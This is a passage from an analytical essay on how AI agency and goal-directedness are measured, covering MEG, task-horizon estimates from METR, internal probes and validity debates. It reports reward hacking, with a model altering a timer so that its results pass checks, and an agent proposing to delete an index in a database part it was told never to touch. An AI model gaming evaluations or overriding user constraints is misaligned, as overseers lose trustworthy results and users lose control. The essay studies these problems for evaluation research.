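| 10% | 0.37 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time is as predictable as one that seeks it that often, so both count as directed with respect to cheese under MEG. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

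Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. But the score adds up over decisions. A mouse that chose correctly only 60 per cent of the time would get about 2 nats over 100 separate decisions, more than a perfect mouse could get from one. So MEG measures how much evidence there is that a system pursues a goal, not how strongly it pursues it.

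Long-term goals leave evidence in the short term. Suppose a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it must then be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's, provided that we consider every possible utility function over tomorrow's state. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of a longer-term goal, but she can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the system is aiming at anything beyond it.

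MEG was tested in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long, because an easier goal is more likely to be reached by luck. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9.

They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour. The score for that function stayed between 32 and 36 whatever the size of the goal. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its behaviour better. The difference was even larger for an agent that made a tenth of its choices at random, which scored 2.4 for the official goal and 26.1 for the best-fitting one. One likely explanation is that in MEG's model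 serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

If a search for a system's goal includes goals about its own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. The researcher has to choose outcomes beyond the text, and if she leaves out the one the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. To calculate MEG, she also has to run other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid of 40 squares but could be impractical for something like a company's software.

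### Whether models use the abilities they have

A weak chess player who badly wants to win finds the best move less often than a strong one, so her moves are less evidence that she wants to win. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

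GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model made full use of those abilities, even if its result was poor.

The difficult part is finding R*. In one task, a model was given up to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues also gave the model the easier task of estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers in which the model judged heights with errors of that size and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest.

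With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest is 17.5. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.1 centimetres, but its towers average 16.4. Its score is its gain over random choice, 1.4 centimetres, divided by the 2.1 centimetres it could have gained, or about 0.67.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks of this kind, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. In one of the harder tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while random actions replaced a fifth of its own and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it.

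Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't bring it up to the level its abilities allowed.

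The scores reflected more than skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but when they also had to work out which towers to build, they did no better than the other models. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task.

It is less clear that this something is goal-directedness. A model that can do each part of a job may still be unable to combine them. Everitt and colleagues answer that the models nearly always had the right overall approach. The researchers also led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. These models generally did better than when they had to organise the job themselves, so the length of the conversation probably wasn't the main problem. But organising a job is also an ability, and a model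 that lacked it would look unmotivated on this measure.

A low score could also come from a competing goal. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving that goal well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. People who worry about AI systems with goals of their own need a measure that covers other goals too. The experiment also excluded reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies, so we learn little from it about the models that run today's agents.

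### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to move one square at a time towards a goal in a grid that it could see in full. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

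The model chose worse moves in larger and more cluttered grids, which could be due to limited ability. So Arghal and colleagues changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring, rotating, and transposing them and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A model that merely tended to move down and to the right would have done much worse when the goal was in the opposite corner.

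In the next test, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its few bad moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. The goal in the prompt explains most of the model's behaviour here, but an unrequested tendency to seek keys explains some of the rest.

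Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason about its move, the best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It located the model's position and the goal to within about two squares on average, but was imprecise about walls. They used these reconstructed maps to test whether the model's bad moves were reasonable given how it seemed to represent the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

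This is an appealing way to separate a mistaken belief from a missing goal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so many bad moves would count as reasonable by chance even on an unrelated map. At every grid size, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction accurately showed what the model believed, the moves should have fitted the reconstruction better. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to picking a single most likely position for the goal and for the model. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but allowing more candidates makes it easier for any move to count as reasonable.

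The model's internal activity also contained some information about its plans. After the model reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before and 25 per cent by chance. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better before the reasoning than after, though it got the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time. Reasoning seems to replace a rough plan of the route with a definite next step.

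A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues altered its internal activity to represent the goal or the model on a different square. The model's moves changed only when they altered all the layers together, and only at certain points in the text. They therefore regard the causal link between these representations and the model's behaviour as an open question.

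### Whether agency depends on a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a set of prior choices, called a reference frame. The paper starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency, which it divides into four, and argues that each one depends on such a choice.

Individuality depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not be part of her depending on what she is doing. Similarly, we could count the coding agent's notes file as part of the agent or as separate from it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes and effects we include, as Kenton and colleagues point out about their own method. Adaptivity depends on which changes count as adapting. A fixed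 rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Normativity, the requirement that a system has goals or norms, matters most for measurement. Abel and colleagues' argument about it has three steps:

1. We can describe any system that has outputs as pursuing a goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
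2. To separate real goals from silly ones, we need some further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help us predict.
3. The choice of principle is arbitrary, so whether a system has a goal depends on the frame.

The first step is correct, since MEG has this problem when the candidate goals can include a system's own actions. The second step follows. But "arbitrary" in the third step could mean either that the system doesn't determine which principle to use or that there is no reason to prefer one principle to another. The argument supports only the first, weaker claim.

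Abel and colleagues say that even a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Suppose it is stuck on a setting that happens to keep the room at 20 degrees in mild weather. In that weather, it behaves like a working thermostat set to 20. If somebody opens a window in January, the working thermostat runs the heater for longer and the broken one doesn't. A principle based on behavior after such changes distinguishes the two thermostats, while one based only on behavior in mild weather doesn't. We have good reason to prefer the first principle, since we can use it to predict which thermostat will keep the room warm.

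Abel and colleagues probably wouldn't object. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that the right standard might be predictive or explanatory power. If so, some frames are better than others, even though agency still depends on the frame.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern unusual cases for MEG. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks like one wandering about. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move serves the supposed goal equally well.

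MEG is zero in both cases, which seems right for a measure of evidence. The mouse in the empty maze may want cheese, but its behavior can't show this until the experimenter adds some.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just to stop another mouse from getting it. An experimenter can rule out some of these by offering other food or removing the other mouse. But more detailed descriptions of the goal will always fit everything she has seen, and she can't test them all. This limits how precisely she can identify the mouse's goal. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the mouse has some goal in this area, because the mouse would go round an obstacle to reach the cheddar under any of the remaining descriptions.

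Other agents make the calculation harder. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They are right that MEG's examples avoid this difficulty, and most AI agents will have to deal with people and other agents. But a quantity can be very hard to calculate and still be the same whoever calculates it.

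They are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. Two systems could pursue the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe trained on one might fail on the other. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. If a mouse has learned to look for something yellow, and the only yellow thing in its world is cheese, then the mouse looks for cheese even though nothing inside it refers to cheese.

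To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its parameters. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment doesn't show that. A network's parameters determine everything it does, and the two tasks used different data, so anyone could run a network on a few examples from each task and probably see which task it had learned. The information was almost certainly in the parameters, in a form the program couldn't find. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the program's limitations might explain the failure. The experiment also has little bearing on Arghal and colleagues' probes, which read the activity of a single model while it works rather than compare the parameters of hundreds of networks. And learning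 to sort data points into two groups is at best a very minimal goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This seems a good way to find dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a frame, because an observer who says that a system persists has to say what it persists in. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept existing measures as useful tools, as long as their users state their assumptions.

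### Relative, as velocity is

Rajcic and Søgaard think that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to observe it. But relations can be objective. A woman walking forwards at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are matters of fact, even though neither is her speed in an absolute sense.

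Like velocity, a MEG score is relative to a frame of reference, which in this case is the set of decisions, possible outcomes, candidate goals and environment that people specify. Two people who specify the same frame and calculate correctly will get the same score. A high score for cheese and a low score for water don't contradict each other, because they measure goal-directedness toward different goals.

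The comparison fails when we convert between frames. We can convert a speed relative to a train into one relative to the ground by adding the train's speed, but we have no general rule for converting a mouse's score for cheese into its score for food. We know that rescaling the value of a goal doesn't change the score, and that a system's score for next week can't exceed its score for tomorrow if it can affect next week only by affecting tomorrow. Otherwise, getting the score in a different frame usually means measuring again.

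Some frames for measuring goal-directedness are better than others, unlike frames for measuring velocity. The speed of a woman walking on a train can be stated equally well relative to the train or to the ground. But a frame that leaves out what a system is pursuing will make its behaviour look more random than it is, and a better frame would predict that behaviour more accurately. People can therefore use evidence to argue about which frame is better. However, a developer who wants a reassuringly low score can get one by measuring directedness towards something the system ignores.

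The coding agent's goal could still be either a working database or passing tests, and its score will be the same either way as long as the tests pass only when the database works. To tell which goal it has, the engineer could leave a damaged column that the agent is bound to notice but no test checks. An agent whose only goal is to pass the tests has no reason to repair it.

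## What does the length of a task tell us about agency?

The engineer can find out how big a job the coding agent finishes, even if she may not be able to tell whether its goal is a working database or a list of passing tests. People often treat the size of the job as a measure of how agentic a system is. The best-known figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models and reports their task horizons. A long horizon is good evidence that a system can do difficult, well-defined work alone. It is much weaker evidence that the system plans far ahead, or that people let it work unsupervised in ordinary use.

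### How METR measures it

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has four steps:

1. People with the relevant skills attempt each task, and METR times them. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length.
2. The model attempts each task several times, in a scaffold that gives it tools. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the usual number at about eight.
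3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent horizon. METR finds the 80 per cent horizon in the same way.

We can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

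The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. They all involved software engineering or research, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so a five-hour horizon isn't a prediction of performance on legal work that takes people five hours.

### A curve through two points

On these tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's David Rein explains the first figure, rounded to "4 hours and 50 minutes", in the AXRP podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

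The two points determine the curve. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of four to one, so (27/289)^β must be a quarter, which makes β about 0.58. At 480 minutes, the formula gives a success rate of about 43 per cent. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so this estimate is near the limit of what the data covers.

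In a simpler model, every minute of a task carries the same chance of a fatal mistake. The success rate would then halve with every additional 289 minutes, and would be 80 per cent at about 93 minutes. The table compares the two models.

| Length of task for a person | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
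| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than the simple model predicts and better on long ones. It failed nearly three in ten of the tasks that take a person an hour, so its horizon of nearly five hours doesn't mean that it could be trusted with every shorter task.

One possible explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours on 70 per cent of tasks and 21 minutes on the other 30 per cent, with a constant chance of failure per minute in each group. If both groups include tasks of every length, the combined success rate is 80 per cent at 27 minutes and 50 per cent at 289, as METR found. The model would then be much better at some kinds of task than others, and the length of a task would matter less than its kind.

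Another possibility is that failures come early, for instance because the model misreads the instructions, and that a model that starts well might be able to correct most of its later mistakes. We can't tell from two points on a curve which explanation is right. If the first is right, the engineer should find out which kind of job hers is, and if the second is right, she should check the log after ten minutes.

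The logistic curve may also be the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80 per cent horizon for Opus 4.5 falls within this 2 to 30 minute range, so a slight improvement in reliability could lengthen it considerably.

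### Figures since Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the new figures generally lay within the confidence intervals of the old ones (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy". There are few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long they would take a person. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limits of its ability.

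METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, at at least 16 hours for a 50 per cent success rate and about 4 hours for an 80 per cent success rate.

The times that people take are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out that METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them increases the estimated task lengths, which raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's timings are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so we know much more about how fast horizons are growing than about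 how long they are.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

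Part of the reason may be that developers can easily reward a model for passing a test or solving an equation, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. This matters for agency because an agent that works for weeks has to decide what is worth doing next without an existing test for those decisions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

In June 2026 METR published three values for the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The values differ because METR scored runs in which the model cheated in different ways, and METR didn't regard any of them as robust.

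A model asked to make a program faster might alter the timer instead. We could count this as a failure, since the program is no faster, or as a success, since the result passes the automatic check. We could also exclude the run, because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the job honestly. The measured time horizon is shortest if we count cheating as failure and longest if we count it as success.

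When a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, moderate differences in that rate produce large differences in the horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if we leave out the runs with cheating, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls as slowly as it does for Opus 4.5, these rates correspond to 50 per cent horizons of about 8, 26 and 68 hours.

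An employer who wants to know how much work the model will deliver should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model might do to get a high score has more reason to examine the cheating. Finding a way to alter the timer takes initiative and some knowledge of the environment it runs in, so the cheating runs may show as much agency as the honest ones, directed at a different goal. A time horizon reflects both skill at a task and willingness to do it, and we can't interpret it without knowing whose standard of success it uses.

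### What human time leaves out

A spreadsheet can add up a ledger that would take a bookkeeper two weeks. It therefore has a task horizon of at least two weeks for arithmetic, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Completing METR's longer tasks is better evidence of agency, because it normally requires a system to try things and respond to the results.

A task can take a person a long time for several reasons. A programmer might spend four hours on a small change, three of them reading about software she has never used. A model that learned about the software in training can skip the reading. Later models that know more will therefore have longer horizons, even if they are no better at sticking to a plan.

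The time a task takes a person is also different from the number of steps it requires. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions in which the best possible agent could complete it. In the paper's example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, even if an agent takes 50 because it keeps failing at one of them. A person could buy the headphones in a few minutes but might need a week to find one missing step in a proof.

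A task horizon also doesn't measure autonomy. METR fixes the level of autonomy in advance by having the model work alone in every run, then measures how well it performs. This is a sensible way to run a test, but the result can't show how much supervision the model gets, or needs, in real work.

The test conditions are also more forgiving than those of most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the model to conserve a scarce resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. The engineer's job differs in all these respects if her colleagues are using the database, computing time is expensive, and one wrong command could delete the invoices. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what we can learn from METR's measure at all.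 That seems too strong, since completing a well-defined 12-hour programming task is an achievement even if the task is tidier than most.

### Shorter horizons at work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to put the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Judging from a general index of AI capability, the expected horizons on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

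Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as 100 minutes for METR could then count as 10 minutes at OpenAI. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. But Naam is comparing company records with horizons estimated from an index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

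Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on tasks its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its capability index.

### How often people step in

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that over half of the 4-to-8-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The agents' time horizon on such tasks would look the same whether people intervened in none of these successes or all, as long as the results were the same.

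OpenAI published further figures in November. According to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of 4-to-8-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The article describes this work as independent. But if the 35 per cent includes tasks in which somebody intervened, and the September proportion still held, the agents completed less than 18 per cent of the longer tasks without help.

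Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of jobs that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If people hand over harder work as soon as agents can manage easier work, success rates will understate the improvement.

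An intervention rate comes much closer to measuring autonomy than a horizon does, but it depends partly on the people supervising. A nervous engineer who corrects the coding agent every half hour will record many unnecessary interventions, while one who is asleep will record none even if the agent works on the wrong database all night. Answering one question about table names also counts the same as rewriting the whole plan. It would be more informative to let the agent continue without help in a random sample of the cases where someone wanted to intervene, and measure how often it still succeeded. That would be safe only where mistakes are easy to undo.

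OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting each eight hours of continuous running as one agent workday. The total rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Somebody with 16 agents can't follow each one closely, so these figures suggest people are giving agents more independence. They don't show that the agents use it well, since an agent stuck on one error for eight hours also adds a workday.

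METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's use of its own models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people remained in control of the research, and that most of the benefit came from using the models as assistants. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates were informal, and people tend to judge their own productivity poorly. If they are even roughly right, AI can have a very large effect on research while people still direct it. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

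### Where long tasks break down

If a small mistake at any step can ruin a task, longer tasks will fail more often even if no single step is hard. Wang, Bai and colleagues give this as part of the reason agents break down, but their results suggest that something else also happens.

The researchers took tasks from websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They made the tasks longer by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. An operating-system task might gain a permission check, and a database task another round of filtering. They collected over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and plotted results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

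As tasks grew longer, success fell only slightly at first, then dropped sharply beyond a certain length. Website and robot tasks reached that point after very small extensions, while operating-system and database tasks could grow further. If errors simply accumulated at a constant rate, success would fall fastest at the beginning. The plateau followed by a drop suggests instead that longer tasks create new problems.

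METR's curve for Opus 4.5 shows the opposite, with more success on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The two results are compatible because METR combines many kinds of task. If success drops sharply after ten minutes on some kinds and after ten hours on others, the combined curve will slope gently.

Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. An agent might:

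- miss a change in its environment
- misunderstand its instructions
- plan badly
- build on an earlier mistake
- make a false assumption
- lose information that no longer fits in its memory
- overlook an instruction that is still in front of it.

They call the last type catastrophic forgetting. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and the agent later proposes deleting an index there during a clean-up step. The agent's plan lacks the stability that Bratman thinks plans need, because the constraint is still in the record but no longer guides what the agent does.

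They conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, but the evidence is better for planning. The first four types made up 72.5 per cent of failures, and forgetting, lost information and false assumptions together made up the other 27.5 per cent. Memory failures could still become more common as tasks get longer.

They checked the model's sorting against one person's on only 40 runs. The model agreed with that person more closely than two human experts agreed with each other, so it may have matched one person's way of applying the categories. They also conclude that bigger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but they plot results for two models that newer ones have since overtaken, and those results can't establish this.

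### Reasoning one step at a time

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents fail at long tasks because they don't look ahead. They argue that a language model reasoning step by step normally picks the action that looks best now, without working out what it will lead to.

They tested this mainly on questions about knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. A question might ask in which country a film's director was born. The agent should follow links from the film to the director, then to the director's birthplace, then to its country. The film also has a link labelled "country", which looks like a perfect match but leads to the country where the film was made. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this kind of choice a myopic trap.

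The agent always had a part of the network that contained a correct route, and its actions had no random effects. The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link:

- Single step takes the link that looks best now.
- Beam search keeps several promising routes but still ranks them by how good each step looks.
- Lookahead follows each option a little way before choosing.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates routes three steps deep, scores each as a whole, and uses the scores to revise its estimate of the first step. It commits to one step, then plans again.

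The table shows accuracy on CWQ, the hardest of three question sets, averaged over four models (two LLaMA models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) and two scaffolds. The other columns show how often the method fell into a trap at the first step and how often it recovered after its first error.

| Method | Accuracy on CWQ | Chose the trap first | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
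| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

All the methods performed about equally well when forced to take the right first step, and all of them failed when forced into the trap, so most of the difference between them came from the first choice. In one of the two scaffolds, the smallest model with FLARE scored 73.9 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for GPT-4o choosing one step at a time.

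Burnell and colleagues thought that poor planning would probably make long tasks harder, but that nobody had yet demonstrated it. This experiment demonstrates it for one kind of task, because the model stayed the same and only how much it looked ahead changed. Planning matters less for tasks without traps, which is why the clerk can copy a thousand letters one line at a time.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that, for any rule that scores actions one step at a time, there is some environment in which the rule gets no reward while a better policy gets an arbitrarily large one. The proof is correct but shows less than it seems to, because an agent that looks three steps ahead can fail in the same way if the consequences arrive at the fourth. A score for the next step can also reflect what usually happens later. For example, an experienced chess player may reject a move without calculating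 because similar moves have gone badly before.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to judge actions in this way. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time with little explicit search, compared with 77.8 per cent for FLARE and 61.3 per cent for ordinary step-by-step prompting. Developers of today's coding agents use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the weaknesses of GPT-4o in this experiment may not carry over to those agents.

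This also makes an agent's planning horizon harder to observe. If the coding agent backs up the database before changing anything, it may have worked out that it could need the copy tomorrow, or it may have learned in training to make backups first. The log and the agent's task horizon could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the engineer could give the agent an unfamiliar job in which the usual first step causes trouble much later, and see whether it chooses a different step.

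## What would a usable operational definition of agency need?

An operational definition specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether, or how far, a term applies. Two engineers using a good one could reach the same verdict on the overnight coding agent even if they disagreed about whether it has beliefs. Most existing definitions leave out something the verdict depends on, such as which software counts as part of the system. Each omission leads to a particular kind of mistake, which shows what a better definition would have to include.

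### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so a psychologist who measures it with a questionnaire has to argue that the score reflects how anxious people are. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of something that isn't "operationally defined".

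An operational definition of agency has to stay close enough to the ordinary idea that what people expect of a high-scoring system is mostly right, and someone has to check that it is. If agency is defined as completing four-hour programming tasks, a test made up of such tasks measures it perfectly. But people who hear that a system scored well on "agency" will expect it to pursue goals in other settings too.

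AI researchers often skip this check. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models. About a fifth of the tests had no definition of what they measured, and nearly half of the definitions for the rest were contested. Only 16 per cent of the papers describing the tests used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

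The evidence about agency in particular is weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the validity of 19 studies of properties that might lead people to lose control of AI. Three concerned agency, and all found signs of it. Two of these came from METR and mostly covered programming and other technical work. The raters judged the construct validity of one of the METR studies insufficient. They concluded that agency in current systems is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence has serious limitations, not that agency is unlikely. Their main reservation is that a system that finishes programming tasks alone might not be able to work alone in a very different field.

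### Which system, which goal, and compared with what

A definition of agency has to specify the model, the scaffold and the permissions. The G7 countries' guiding principles on AI single out "the most advanced" models. Osmond and Jego object that an enormous model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one has a good deal if it runs in a loop and can change a database. A rule aimed at advanced models could therefore cover a text-only chatbot and miss an agent built on last year's model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of its time-horizon paper, already specifies two of the three components, since it describes each agent tested as a model together with a scaffold. Permissions matter just as much, because the coding agent couldn't move anything with read-only access to the database.

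The tester also has to state the reference frame, starting with the goals she is considering. If she considers every possible goal, some goal will fit whatever the system does. Abel and colleagues mention the extreme case of a goal on which all outcomes are equally good, which fits any behaviour. She also has to state the range of environments, because a thermostat stuck on one setting looks like a working one in mild weather.

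The last part of the frame is a baseline. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a study of ten popular tests of agents. In that study, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking alone. On such a test, a score of 69 per cent is only halfway between the score for doing nothing and a perfect score.

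### Changing the circumstances

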